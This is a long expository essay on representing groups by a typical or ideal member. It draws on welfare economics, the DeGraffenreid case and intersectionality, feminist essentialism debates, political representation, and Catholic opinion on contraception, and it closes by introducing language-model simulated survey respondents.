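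A representative consumer can avoid contradicting everyone without such redistribution. Dow and Werlang (1986), in *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer*, show that whenever the representative never contradicts everyone, some social welfare function agrees with its preferences. But that function may be one nobody would choose for making policy.

In many other cases the conflict is possible but small. Jerison's 56 percent depends on unusual tastes. Both of his consumers buy less of the second good as they get richer, and he adds in his 2006 revision that large conflicts require a *Giffen good*, which the representative buys more of when its price rises. If people's shares of income are fixed and they buy more of every good as they get richer, large conflicts can't occur with the price changes that economists usually study. They also can't occur if the representative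 has homothetic preferences, as it does in most macroeconomic models. When such a representative divides its spending equally between two goods and the price of one doubles, the compensation it needs is within about 6 percent of what the real consumers need.

Jerison applied this to Lucas's claim that a representative American would give up 42 percent of initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3 to 6 percent a year. The largest disagreements Jerison could construct between such a representative and the people it represents were 2.2 percent under one set of assumptions and 3.4 percent under another. Disagreements of this size are too small to explain Lucas's 42 percent, though that figure may be wrong for other reasons.

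### If the device is only for prediction

The usual defense of the representative consumer is that it merely predicts what people will buy. Maffezzoli (2015), in the macroeconomics slides *Lecture 2*, distinguishes a *positive* representative household, whose choices match the group's totals, from a *normative* one, which economists can also use to judge whether people are better off. A representative household can be positive without being normative.

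This is a reasonable defense of a forecast of coffee sales, but it rules out using the same models to say which policy is best, as economists often do. Kirman writes that he could easily have cited papers that treat the representative's welfare as society's, but didn't want to anger his colleagues. Lucas's 42 percent is also a claim about what people would be willing to sacrifice, so anyone who uses the representative only for prediction can't make it.

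Using a representative consumer to predict demand can also be difficult. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) notes that economists still commonly assume one when estimating demand, and that the assumption requires care when people differ in which goods they don't buy at all. Someone who has already given up coffee can't buy less of it when the price rises again, but people who still buy it can. Total demand then mixes several patterns of behavior, and there may be no single consumer whose choices would match it at all prices.

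Even a representative who predicts demand perfectly and never prefers what everyone rejects can understate how much people gain. If the price of coffee halves, Rosa is as well off as if her income had doubled at the old prices, a gain of $100, and Tom gains nothing. Their representative, who splits $200 equally between the drinks, gains the equivalent of about $83. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that for homothetic consumers the representative always gives the lowest estimate of the gain consistent with total demand. They suggest this may be why recent studies have found surprisingly small benefits from international trade.

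The $83 would be correct for two people who each split their money equally between coffee and tea. That pair would have the same total demand as Rosa and Tom, so an analyst couldn't distinguish the two pairs from sales totals but could from individual receipts. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) develops a test based on this idea, using the variance of people's purchases as well as the mean to check whether a representative consumer is suitable for judging welfare.

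Jerison adds that a representative's preferences give more weight to richer people, because they buy more. If Rosa had $190 and Tom had $10, their representative would spend 95 percent of its money on coffee. It would welcome a policy that made coffee 10 percent cheaper and doubled the price of tea, because its cost of living would fall about 6 percent. Tom could then buy only half as much tea.

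## Black women at General Motors: when a typical member stands for a social group

Rosa and Tom together bought the same amounts of coffee and tea as two people who each split their money between the drinks, so sales totals could not show what each person wanted. Hiring totals can leave out just as much about an employer, which was part of the difficulty for five car workers who sued General Motors in the 1970s.

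In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a federal district court case in eastern Missouri, five Black women challenged layoffs at General Motors' St. Louis plant. Until May 1970 the plant kept women off the assembly line. The company said Missouri limited women to a nine-hour workday, so sending them home on time could disrupt production. Some women made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but none of them were Black. Before 1970 the plant employed only one Black woman, a janitor.

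In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors laid off its most recently hired workers first, as its union agreement required. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) reports that every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The five plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule continued the effects of the plant's earlier discrimination. If the plant had been open to them, they would have applied between 1965 and 1967 and had several more years of seniority.

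Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or by sex. Judge Harris Wangelin let the women argue either kind of discrimination, "but not a combination of both", which he thought would create a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended. He rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, though those women were white. He also dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another suit against the company, although they objected that their case wasn't purely about race. As Crenshaw notes, the plaintiffs in that suit later won part of their case, but that court never considered the seniority rule.

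An appeals court said in 1977 that it did not entirely share Wangelin's reasoning, but it still rejected the claim about the layoffs. The Supreme Court had just ruled that Title VII protects neutral seniority systems even if they perpetuate discrimination from before the law took effect. So the women would probably have lost this claim even if Wangelin had let them sue as Black women.

### How a firm can look fair twice

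Suppose two firms each receive 300 applications and hire half of the applicants:

| | Applicants | Hired by Firm A | Hired by Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 120 | 60 | 50 |
| White women | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Black men | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Black women | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| All women | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All Black applicants | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Both firms hire half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. Firm A also hires half of the applicants in each combination of race and sex, while Firm B hires no Black women. The totals can't distinguish the two firms because they don't determine how many Black women each one hires. Replacing a Black woman and a white man with a white woman and a Black man leaves every total the same.

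In Firm B, women and men do equally well overall, but this doesn't describe any individual applicant's situation. Being a woman raises a white applicant's chance from 42 percent to 62.5 percent and lowers a Black applicant's from 62.5 percent to zero.

A real firm is unlikely to balance its totals so neatly. If Firm B hired half of every group except Black women, it would hire 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, and a court might notice the gap or attribute it to chance. Wangelin's check was looser than a comparison of rates, because he required only that the company had hired some women.

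### Whose experience counted as typical

Crenshaw, a legal scholar, used the case to introduce *intersectionality*, the idea that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can face treatment that an account of either group alone would leave out. She argues that the court let white women's experience define sex discrimination and Black men's experience define race discrimination. Black women then had protection only where their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

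This is partly because most American women are white, so any summary of all women's experience will mostly reflect that of white women. But about half of Black Americans are women, so population shares can't explain why Black men should be treated as typical of Black people. Crenshaw argues that judges look for people who would have been treated well *but for* one characteristic. A white woman wasn't harmed by her race, so she can compare herself with a white man and attribute the whole difference in treatment to her sex.

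However, the *but for* test helps Black women more than Crenshaw suggests. A Black woman whom Firm B rejects would have had a good chance if she had been a man, and an equally good chance if she had been white. The test therefore detects both sex and race discrimination, as long as the judge applies it to her rather than to women in general. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read Title VII as protecting individuals rather than groups, and accepted that an event can have several *but for* causes.

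Crenshaw's point does hold for a firm that hires only white men. The firm would still reject a Black woman if only her sex or only her race were different, so neither trait passes the test by itself. Totals would expose this firm immediately because it employs no women, but they miss another employer that the test catches.

Wangelin also feared that such claims would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and a medium-sized company would have nobody in many of them, much as ten ordinary measurements left the Air Force without an average man. But a court doesn't have to recognize every combination in advance to let plaintiffs try to prove that an employer singled out theirs. Crenshaw adds that courts had never raised this objection to reverse discrimination claims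 by white men, who are also defined by both race and sex. She also acknowledges that some courts had already ruled that Title VII protects Black women.

Small groups do create a problem of proof. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman accused her employer of discriminating by race and sex in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held at least 70 percent of the first-level supervisory jobs, white women never more than 3.3 percent, and Black women never more than 2.2 percent. The court would not let Moore represent all the women at the company because she had complained of discrimination "only as a Black female", so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. Promoting two more Black women would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court thought this shortfall was too small to count as evidence of discrimination.

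One court refused to let Black women sue as Black women, and another treated a Black woman as unable to represent anyone else. Crenshaw acknowledges that she may seem to object both to courts treating Black women the same as others and to courts treating them differently. She responds by comparing discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident can involve cars from one direction or several. Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, both at once, or a kind directed only at them. Which of these happened depends on the employer. Hughes had promoted so few women of any race that Moore's figures for women as a whole were good evidence.

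Crenshaw would rather start with the people who face the most kinds of disadvantage, because she thinks a remedy for them would help everyone else. She pictures disadvantaged people standing on one another's shoulders in a basement, where only those at the top can climb out. This image is less convincing than the intersection, because disadvantages don't always stack. American police stop Black men far more often than Black women, so a policy on police stops that started from Black women's experience could miss most of the problem. Black women also differ from one another in income, age and other ways, so using a typical Black woman to represent them all could overlook some of them too.

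### "Woman as such"

The same difficulty arises outside the courts when people say what women are like or what they want. Crenshaw asks how anyone can claim that "women are," "women believe" or "women need" something if the claim doesn't fit Black women. For example, feminist writers of the time often said that society teaches everyone to see men as powerful and women as passive. Crenshaw replies that American society has not seen Black men as powerful or Black women as passive.

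In *Inessential Woman* (1988), the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman gives a general account of how such statements go wrong. A theorist who wants to know what being a woman involves, apart from race and class, naturally looks for women whose race and class cause them no trouble. The theorist then presents the lives of white middle-class women as the condition of women in general. But these women also have a race and a class, and both affect how others treat them as women. Spelman says this mistake treats a woman's identity like a string of toy beads that snap apart, as if her womanhood could be separated from the rest of her and were the same in every woman.

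Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* (1949) is one of Spelman's main examples. Beauvoir often compares the situation of women with that of Black Americans, Jews or workers, which leaves out the women who belong to those groups. Deutscher (2016), in *For a Saturated Intersectionality*, quotes Spelman's question about Beauvoir, "just who does she think 'we' is?" Crenshaw finds a similar omission in the phrase "Blacks and women", which people often use as if nobody were both.

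Philosophers call the view being criticized *essentialism*. Stone's *Essentialism and Anti-Essentialism in Feminist Philosophy* defines it as the belief that some properties are necessary for being a woman, and that all women therefore share them. These properties can be social as well as biological. The legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon thought that society makes women into sexual objects, and the political theorist Nancy Hartsock emphasized women's responsibility for domestic work. Both accounts are essentialist in Stone's sense if they are meant to cover every woman. Critics answered that no such account fits every woman, and that these accounts usually treat privileged women as the norm.

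Defining women by shared traits, as essentialism does, seems to leave some women out. But if we reject essentialism and hold that women share nothing, it is hard to say what makes them a group. It is then also hard to say that society treats them unjustly as a group or that they have a reason to act together.

This dilemma is less severe for statistics than for theories. A researcher who reports that women earn less than men on average needs a way to decide whom to count, but does not have to assume that the women share an outlook. People can also exclude part of a group without having a theory of what the group is. *Exclusion and Essentialism in Feminist Theory* (2020) distinguishes exclusion from essentialism, and *DeGraffenreid* illustrates the difference, since Wangelin excluded Black women from the comparison without defining "woman".

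### A group without shared traits

One reply, known as *strategic essentialism*, is to keep talking as if women were alike because doing so is useful. Stone's example is the philosopher Luce Irigaray, who wrote that women's bodily rhythms attune them to nature, so that disasters like Chernobyl harm them especially. This claim is doubtful, but it might inspire women to campaign against pollution. However, a campaign based on a false picture of women may fight problems that only some women have, or that none do.

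The historian Denise Riley replies that women may not really be a single group, but the world behaves as if they were, and a political movement can do the same. Stone objects that if institutions treated all women alike, women would have much experience in common, and essentialism would be at least partly true. If institutions instead act on many different ideas of women, a movement can't oppose them all with a single fiction.

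The nine-hour rule is hard to fit into either half of this objection. Missouri applied it to all women, and at General Motors it kept all of them off the assembly line. But white women could still work in the cushion room, which was closed to Black women, so the same treatment produced different experiences. A campaign against the rule still wouldn't have needed a fiction, because the rule did restrict every woman at the plant.

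Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, built a theory on this kind of case in *Gender as Seriality* (1994). She took from Jean-Paul Sartre the idea of a *series*, a collection of people linked only by having to deal with the same things. People waiting at a bus stop are a series. The route and the timetable constrain them all, although they have different destinations and may never speak to each other. They become a group with a common aim only when they start to complain together and organize, as they may if the bus doesn't come. For Young, women are a series because they all have to deal with a division of labor by sex and with the expectation that they will desire men, whatever each of them thinks of these.

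Stone replies that these expectations vary so much between societies that they can't unify all women unless Young assumes they share some content, which would be essentialism again. Nielsen likewise concludes that Young only moved the problem. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find one series that contains all women everywhere. It matters less for a particular law or workplace, where we can check whether the same rule applies to everyone. Young may not need more than that. *Le genre, structure sérielle* (Young 2007), the French version of the essay, describes feminism as coalitions on particular aspects of women's situation, rather than a movement that starts from women as a whole.

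The philosopher Sally Haslanger accepts that a definition is needed but bases it on social position. In *Gender and Race* (2000), she proposes, roughly, that someone is a woman if other people systematically subordinate her in some respect and single her out for this because of bodily features that they take as signs of a female role in reproduction. The phrase "in some respect" allows the definition to cover both a woman who is poorly paid and one who cannot vote, without requiring that they have any experience or opinion in common.

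Haslanger's definition of women still excludes a queen whom nobody subordinates, and the philosopher Katharine Jenkins objects in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that it also excludes a trans woman whom others don't perceive as female. Haslanger accepts the first result because she aims to identify people who suffer a particular injustice, which the queen does not. That is reasonable for a theory of injustice, but a pollster who asks what women want and means to include the queen needs a different definition.

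Stone herself proposes that women are a group because they share a history. Each woman takes over existing ideas of femininity and adapts them to her circumstances, so her version overlaps with earlier ones. A woman's version may overlap with her mother's, and her mother's with her grandmother's, even if the woman's and her grandmother's have nothing in common. A group linked in this way doesn't need a feature that all its members share. Stone concludes that women should work in coalitions, which must leave room for serious conflict.

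### Position, interest and wants

These replies show at most that women can share a position, not that they share an interest (that the same change would benefit them) or want the same thing.

A white woman who had worked in the cushion room since 1960 and a Black woman hired in 1971 would have shared a position when the plant barred women from the assembly line, even though only the white woman worked at the plant then. Their interests would have conflicted in the layoffs of 1974, because a seniority rule that protected the white woman's job would have put the Black woman out of work. Crenshaw describes a wider conflict of this kind, in which many white women entered previously closed professions by passing their domestic work to poor and minority women.

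A person's interests also don't determine what she wants. The woman who lost her job might still support layoffs by seniority because she thinks managers would otherwise fire whomever they disliked. Another might want back pay but not want to return to the plant.

Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. Employment records and the text of a law can establish a shared position. To establish a shared interest, someone has to work out how a change would affect different members and decide what counts as a benefit. The only good way to find out what the members want is to ask them. People who infer wants directly from identity skip two steps. Language models that treat a respondent's sex or race as decisive do the same. Women also have no shared doctrine, as members of a church do, from which one could at least learn what a member is supposed to want.

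### Who may speak for the group

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Nobody elects them, so a judge decides whether they can adequately represent the others. In *Payne v. Travenol*, which began in 1972, two Black women and a Black man accused a pharmaceutical company of racial discrimination. The man withdrew before the trial for religious reasons. The court then ruled that the women could not represent Black men because the two groups' interests might conflict. It found extensive racial discrimination at the plant but awarded back pay and extra seniority only to the women.

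The conflict was real, since moving one worker up a seniority list moves another down. But it concerned how to divide the remedy, while everyone in the class had the same interest in proving the discrimination. The court could have given the men separate representation for the remedy stage. A dissenting appeals judge pointed out that the women's lawyers had already proved discrimination against Black men, which was good evidence that they could represent the men.

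Outside court, usually nobody makes such a check. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand and judge what is said. She adds that privileged people who speak for others have often strengthened their own position at the others' expense. She mentions Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person about the lives of Indigenous women. Indigenous writers asked Cameron to "move over", and she agreed.

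Alcoff nevertheless rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves. Someone who stays silent may be abandoning people who can't get a hearing, and even people who describe only their own lives affect how listeners see others like them. She suggests that speakers examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for it and look at its likely effects. The effects matter, but they don't show whether a speaker was accurate, since a speech that helps a group win better wages can still misreport what its members wanted.

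In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge answers with a contingent "yes". She argues that shared identity between representatives and constituents helps most when members of the group distrust outsiders, or when an issue is so new that voters and parties have not yet formed positions on it. In 1993, for example, Carol Moseley Braun, then the only Black member of the US Senate, persuaded it to reverse a vote to renew a design patent on an emblem containing the Confederate flag. No candidate was likely to have campaigned on this, and her colleagues had not seen its importance. Mansbridge adds that members of the group in office show that people like them are able to govern, and can make institutions more legitimate in the eyes of people those institutions once excluded.

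These reasons don't require all members to share an essence, but Mansbridge warns that the practice can encourage people to believe they do. Voters may also watch a representative less closely because she seems to be one of them. Mansbridge recommends having several representatives from a group, with different backgrounds and opinions. This addresses Crenshaw's problem well in a large legislature, but less well on a committee with one seat for "women".

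Many people speak or act for a group without having been elected or formally appointed to do so. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin calls them *informal political representatives*. In her account, an audience makes someone a representative by treating that person as one, even if the person never sought the role or doesn't know they have it. Because this treatment gives representatives power over how others treat the group, Salkin argues that they acquire duties to its members, such as consulting them and allowing them to object. These duties can be demanding for someone who merely gave an interview, so it makes sense that they should grow with the person's influence.

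In Atlanta in 1895, Booker T. Washington told a largely white audience that Black southerners should put work and education ahead of agitation for social equality. White politicians and donors soon treated him as the spokesman for Black Americans. W. E. B. Du Bois objected in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) that this was silencing honest critics within the group. Those critics could not vote Washington out because he had not been elected.

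## Catholics and contraception: doctrine, majority opinion and the ideal believer

The pope's office entitles him to speak for the Catholic Church, whereas Booker T. Washington held no office that entitled him to speak for Black Americans. In his encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, a letter on doctrine, Paul VI (1968) upheld the Church's ban on contraception. Married couples may space births by having sex only on infertile days, but not by using condoms, the pill or sterilization. Most Catholics surveyed want the Church to allow birth control.

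The Church and pollsters give different answers about what Catholics want on contraception. A third approach is to ask what an ideal Catholic would want, but Catholics on both sides of the dispute think that person would agree with them.

### What Catholics tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) describes a February 2025 survey of 1,787 American Catholics. The table gives the percentage who thought the Church should allow each practice. Roughly three in ten American Catholics say they attend Mass every week.

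| | All Catholics | Weekly Mass attenders |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 84 | 72 |
| In vitro fertilization | 83 | 71 |
| Communion for unmarried people living with a partner | 76 | 59 |
| Women as deacons | 68 | 54 |
| Marriage for priests | 63 | 49 |
| Women as priests | 59 | 41 |

Among Catholics who attend Mass less than weekly or never, 90 percent would allow birth control. A clear majority of observant Catholics would too, so it hardly matters whether a pollster counts them alone or all Catholics. The choice matters a great deal when the question is about women priests, because most weekly attenders oppose ordaining women.

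Regular Mass attendance may lead people to accept the Church's teaching, but people who reject the teaching may also stop attending. If many do, a pollster who counts only weekly attenders leaves out people who stopped attending because they disagreed.

Among weekly attenders, 72 percent would allow birth control, but 53 percent said the Church should stick to its traditional teachings even if it gets smaller. The two figures add up to 125 percent, so at least a quarter must have said both. These people may want the Church to keep most of its teachings and change this one.

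Pew Research Center's *Many Catholics in the U.S. and Latin America* (2024) found that most Catholics in each of the seven countries it covered also favored allowing birth control. Support ranged from 63 percent in Brazil to 86 percent in Argentina. Over the previous decade, it had risen by 12 points in Peru and fallen by 12 in Brazil. All seven countries are in the Americas, so these figures can't establish what most of the world's Catholics think.

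A smaller problem is the wording of Pew's question, which asked whether the Church should let Catholics "use birth control". That could include the natural methods the Church already accepts. A few respondents may have meant only those methods, but probably too few to explain majorities of this size.

### The commission and the pope

The Church came close to changing its teaching in the 1960s. Pope John XXIII set up a commission on birth control, and Paul VI enlarged it. Sixty-five people, including theologians, doctors and economists, took part in its final session in 1966, according to the National Catholic Reporter, an American newspaper that published the commission's leaked papers in 1967.

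Most of the commission wanted to allow contraception. Fuchs, Sigmond and colleagues (1966) made the case in *Pontifical Commission on Birth Control*, a text that six theologians wrote and thirteen others signed. They pointed out that the Church already let couples limit sex to infertile days to avoid pregnancy. In their view, a marriage as a whole should be open to children, but each sexual act need not be. They also appealed to the convictions of ordinary believers, who could not accept that God required long and "often heroic" abstinence of couples who needed to limit their families.

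Four theologians approved a report against any change. They admitted that they had no conclusive argument from reason alone and relied mainly on the Church's authority. They argued that the Church could not have imposed such a heavy burden in Christ's name for centuries if Christ had not imposed it. They added that if contraception was acceptable, the Holy Spirit must have guided the Protestant churches that had allowed it better than it had guided the popes. Their opponents replied that the Church had been wrong about marriage before. Theologians had once commonly taught that married couples sinned by having sex unless they intended to conceive or to give the other partner an outlet for sexual desire, and no one still taught this.

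Catholics for Choice, which campaigns against the Church's position, reports in its account *Humanae Vitae* that the bishops on the commission voted nine to three for change, with three abstentions. Paul VI sided with the minority. He wrote that he was giving his answer "by virtue of the mandate entrusted to us by Christ".

Some Catholics dispute the usual version of these events. The theologian Germain Grisez complained that supporters of contraception had shaped it, Mann reports in *New documents reveal inner workings of papal birth control commission*. Catholic Bridge, a Catholic website, says that whoever leaked the papers invented the labels "Majority Report" and "Minority Report", although the two texts were not counterparts. This objection to the labels is fair, since the first text was a draft statement on marriage and the second was a summary of arguments, which the majority had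 answered in a separate paper. But it doesn't change how the commission's members divided.

A poll of the commission would not have predicted the pope's decision, because its members only advised him. In this respect the Church is an organized group like a court, whose ruling can differ from what most of its judges would have concluded separately. But few Catholics agreed to this way of deciding, since most joined as infants. The Church also presents its teaching as true, not as a summary of what its members want, so their opinions can matter only as evidence of the truth.

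### The sense of the faithful

*Sensus Fidei in the Life of the Church* (2014) sets out the Church's theory of how much weight to give this evidence. The International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who advise the Vatican, wrote it partly to prepare for a meeting of bishops on the family, according to The Holy See (2014).

In this theory, the Holy Spirit gives baptized people an instinct for recognizing true Christian teaching, called the *sense of the faith*. The Church as a whole has the same instinct, called the *sense of the faithful*. When believers, including the bishops, converge on a doctrine and live by it, their agreement is a "sure criterion" for determining that the doctrine belongs to the faith.

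The theologians give examples in which laypeople were ahead of the clergy. In the fourth century, many bishops wavered for decades after a council affirmed that Christ was divine. The nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman thought that ordinary believers had preserved the doctrine. In about 306 another council forbade Christians to take interest on loans, but by 1830 the Church tolerated it, partly because Catholics in business had come to see lending differently. Popes also asked bishops about the devotion of their people before defining two doctrines about Mary, in 1854 and 1950.

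However, the International Theological Commission denies that a majority of Catholics can settle a question of doctrine. People's opinions change with the mood of their time and culture, and Catholics absorb many influences besides their faith. In the Bible and in Church history, the people who kept the faith were often a minority. The theologians add that the Church is not a democracy, because it has its structure from Christ and not from its members. They name six qualities that believers need if their convictions are to count:

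- They take an active part in the life of the Church, including prayer, the sacraments and service. "Formal membership" is not enough.
- They listen to the word of God in the Bible and in the Church's tradition.
- They accept that reason has a proper role in faith.
- They are willing to listen to the *magisterium*, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops.
- They seek holiness, which includes humility and joy.
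- They try to build up the Church rather than divide it.

Giving more weight to witnesses who know the subject is sensible. A wine competition, for example, uses judges with trained palates. But if it admitted only judges who already preferred a certain wine, their verdict would not show that the wine was good. The fourth quality, together with a passage that makes acceptance of the Church's moral teaching part of active participation, could create this problem. Applied strictly, these requirements would disqualify everyone who rejects *Humanae Vitae*, and the remaining believers would support it unanimously. The magisterium also has the final say on whether an opinion expresses the sense of the faithful.

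The theologians can't mean the requirement that strictly, since their own example of lending at interest depends on laypeople whose experience did not fit the existing rule. They reject resistance to the magisterium "as a matter of principle", which leaves room for a believer who listens, tries to accept a teaching and still can't. They also write that when most believers reject a decision, they may lack faith, or the authorities may not have consulted them properly.

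On this looser reading, the finding that 72 percent of weekly attenders would allow birth control is modest evidence against the ban. It is only modest because attendance reflects just part of one of the six qualities, and polls can't measure humility. Supporters of *Humanae Vitae* can attribute the figure to modern culture and critics can attribute it to the faithful's instinct for the truth, but the figure itself doesn't favor either explanation.

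### True scientists and true Catholics

People also distinguish formal membership from real participation in ordinary language. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* gives the example of a physics professor who spends her days running experiments. If she doesn't care what the evidence shows, people may say she is a scientist in one sense but not in another. Someone with no training who follows the evidence wherever it leads may be a scientist only in the second sense.

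Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described such *dual-character concepts* in a 2013 paper with five experiments. The first compared 20 words that they expected to have both senses with 20 that they expected to have only one. People rated, on a seven-point scale, how natural it sounded to call someone or something a "good" example of each category and a "true" one. Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021) explain in *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?* that "good artist" and "true artist" both sound natural but differ in meaning, because the first concerns skill and the second concerns values. "Good bus driver" also sounds natural, but "true bus driver" sounds odd.

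In three further experiments, people considered cases that had the usual concrete features of a category but lacked the value associated with it. They judged these cases to be members of the category in one sense but not in the other. The last experiment tested the theory with invented concepts.

"Catholic" seems to work in the same way. A baptized person who never prays is a Catholic in the Church's records, and Pew would count them as one if they identified that way, but a priest might say they aren't truly Catholic. The two senses make general statements ambiguous. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, imagines someone who sees a teacher insulting a student and says, "A teacher tries to help her students." The speaker is stating an ideal, so a survey showing that many teachers are unhelpful wouldn't prove the statement wrong. "Catholics don't use contraception" can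 also state an ideal, or it can be a false claim about what most Catholics do.

Phillips and Plunkett (2023) doubt that these words have a special structure. Their three studies suggest that more general features of language explain why people accept such sentences. If they are right, "true Catholic" may emphasize certain values without "Catholic" having a second meaning. Listeners could still mistake a statement of the ideal for a report about the members.

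### How ideals affect what seems normal

People also mix ideals into judgments that sound purely statistical. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 Americans online about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. A third of the participants estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. These are five of the results:

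| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as chance would produce. But the ideal had a strong influence for lies, almost none for bullying and none for late doctors.

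In another study, 542 people rated descriptions of six members of each of eight categories, including grandmothers, dogs and hospitals. Some rated how average each one was, some how ideal, and others how good or typical an example it was. The grandmother they rated most average was a 70-year-old who loves her grandchildren but is sometimes grumpy and wants to be alone. They rated a sweeter grandmother, who knits and tells stories, as less average but a better example of a grandmother.

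These comparisons can't prove that the ideal causes the difference, so Bear and Knobe ran an experiment with an invented hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths, each graded from A to F for how well it worked. They varied whether most of the tools were short or long, and randomly chose which length worked best (the ideal length) for each participant. Some participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, while others adjusted it to show an average one. People made the normal stagnar longer when the ideal length was longer, and the ideal had a slightly larger effect than the average (standardized coefficients of 0.32 and 0.23). People's average stagnars did not shift toward the ideal length, so misremembered lengths didn't explain the result. But the ideal and the average together explained only 15 percent of the variation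 in what people called normal.

The experiment suggests that two people can see the same facts about a group and disagree about what a normal member is like because they have different ideals. Bear and Knobe didn't ask about religion, but many people may well think a "normal Catholic" goes to Mass every week, though most American Catholics don't. A bishop and a reformer could read the same Pew figures and describe different normal Catholics without noticing that their ideals had influenced them.

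### Whose ideal?

The ideal member is a Platonic idea. Plato thought the things around us are imperfect copies of perfect forms. Nobody has drawn a perfect circle, and students learn what a circle is from its definition, not from a collection of drawings. If a group's members are imperfect copies, averaging their opinions is the wrong way to find the ideal. On contraception, the average American Catholic differs from the Church's ideal believer, although Quetelet hoped the average man would also be the ideal one.

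An ideal member has some advantages over other summaries because it is a single imagined person. Its views can be consistent, which majority views often aren't, and a real person could hold them. But an ideal member can easily violate the unanimity condition. For example, if every living Catholic wanted to allow the pill, a perfect Catholic who followed *Humanae Vitae* would still oppose it.

A more serious objection is that whoever describes the ideal takes sides in the members' own dispute. One Catholic might say that a perfect believer trusts the pope's judgment over her own. Another might say she follows her conscience after careful study and prayer, and so could agree with the nineteen theologians of 1966. The sense of the faithful doesn't settle this, because both sides appeal to it. Aleteia (2014) quotes a newspaper editorial that invoked it to support ordaining women, citing "countless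 conversations in parish halls". The pope and bishops had rejected women's ordination, and most weekly attenders in Pew's survey also opposed it.

The problem arises even within one person. A Catholic who attends Mass weekly may want both traditional teachings and birth control. An ideal version of that person might give up either wish, or keep both by deciding that the ban on contraception isn't central to the tradition. Someone has to choose among these versions, and that choice determines what the ideal Catholic wants.

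### When an ideal belongs to the group

Defenders of the ideal member can reply that a shared ideal defines some groups. The Catholic Church would be a different organization without its beliefs about God and Christ, whereas left-handed people would remain left-handed whatever they believed. On this view, an observer who describes the Church's ideal is describing something that belongs to the group.

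This reply works for churches whose members share a creed, and best where they also have a recognized way to settle what it requires. The Catholic Church has the magisterium, its teaching authority, so an outsider can state the official ideal on contraception without having to decide what it should be. In a church with no central authority, members who share a creed may have no agreed answer on contraception. But even the official Catholic ideal shows what the Church asks of its members, not what they want. A Catholic who takes the pill and thinks the ban is mistaken doesn't secretly want to obey it.

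The reply also works for many professions. Doctors take on a duty to care for patients and keep their secrets, so "doctors keep secrets" is a fair statement of the profession's ideal even if some of them gossip, and a medical board can punish those who do. Bus drivers have duties too, but "true bus driver" sounds odd, so the test of language misses some groups with a shared standard. A profession's ideal covers only some questions. We can infer from it that a good doctor wants her patients to recover, but not whether doctors want higher pay or a different system of health insurance.

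Age groups have no such ideal, so someone who describes the perfect young person is recommending a way to be young. People can understand a phrase like "a real man" even if men share no such ideal, because speakers can apply an ideal to a group whose members never adopted it.

Nationalities are a slightly harder case, because immigrants who become citizens often swear an oath. But most people are citizens by birth, and loyalty to a constitution leaves most political questions open. In a familiar example of bad reasoning, a man says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When he hears of one who does, he answers that no *true* Scotsman does. He has protected his claim by replacing the people of Scotland with an ideal he made up.

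He could instead ask Scots what they think a true Scot would want. Their answers would probably differ, so he would still need a rule for combining them, just as he would if he had asked what they wanted themselves. Anyone who tried to idealize humanity as a whole would have the same problem.

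## Simulated survey respondents: asking a language model what a group thinks

Researchers and companies use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, to simulate survey respondents. They tell a model to reply as a particular person or a member of a group would, and treat the replies as survey data. They do this because a model can produce replies in seconds, while surveying thousands of Scots or Catholics can take months. These simulated respondents are also called synthetic users or silicon samples.

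The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her co-authors made the method well known in 2023. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of real respondents to American election surveys and had it answer as each person. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, reports that the simulated votes in three presidential elections correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. But presidential votes are easier to predict than answers to most survey questions, because American voters are so polarized.

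### From a group label to a digital twin

In the crudest method, the user gives the model only a group label, either by asking what young people think of rent caps or by telling it to answer as a young person. The user may not be able to tell which summary of the group the answer represents. If the question is what Catholics think about contraception, for example, the model could give the Church's doctrine, the majority view in polls or a blend of the two.

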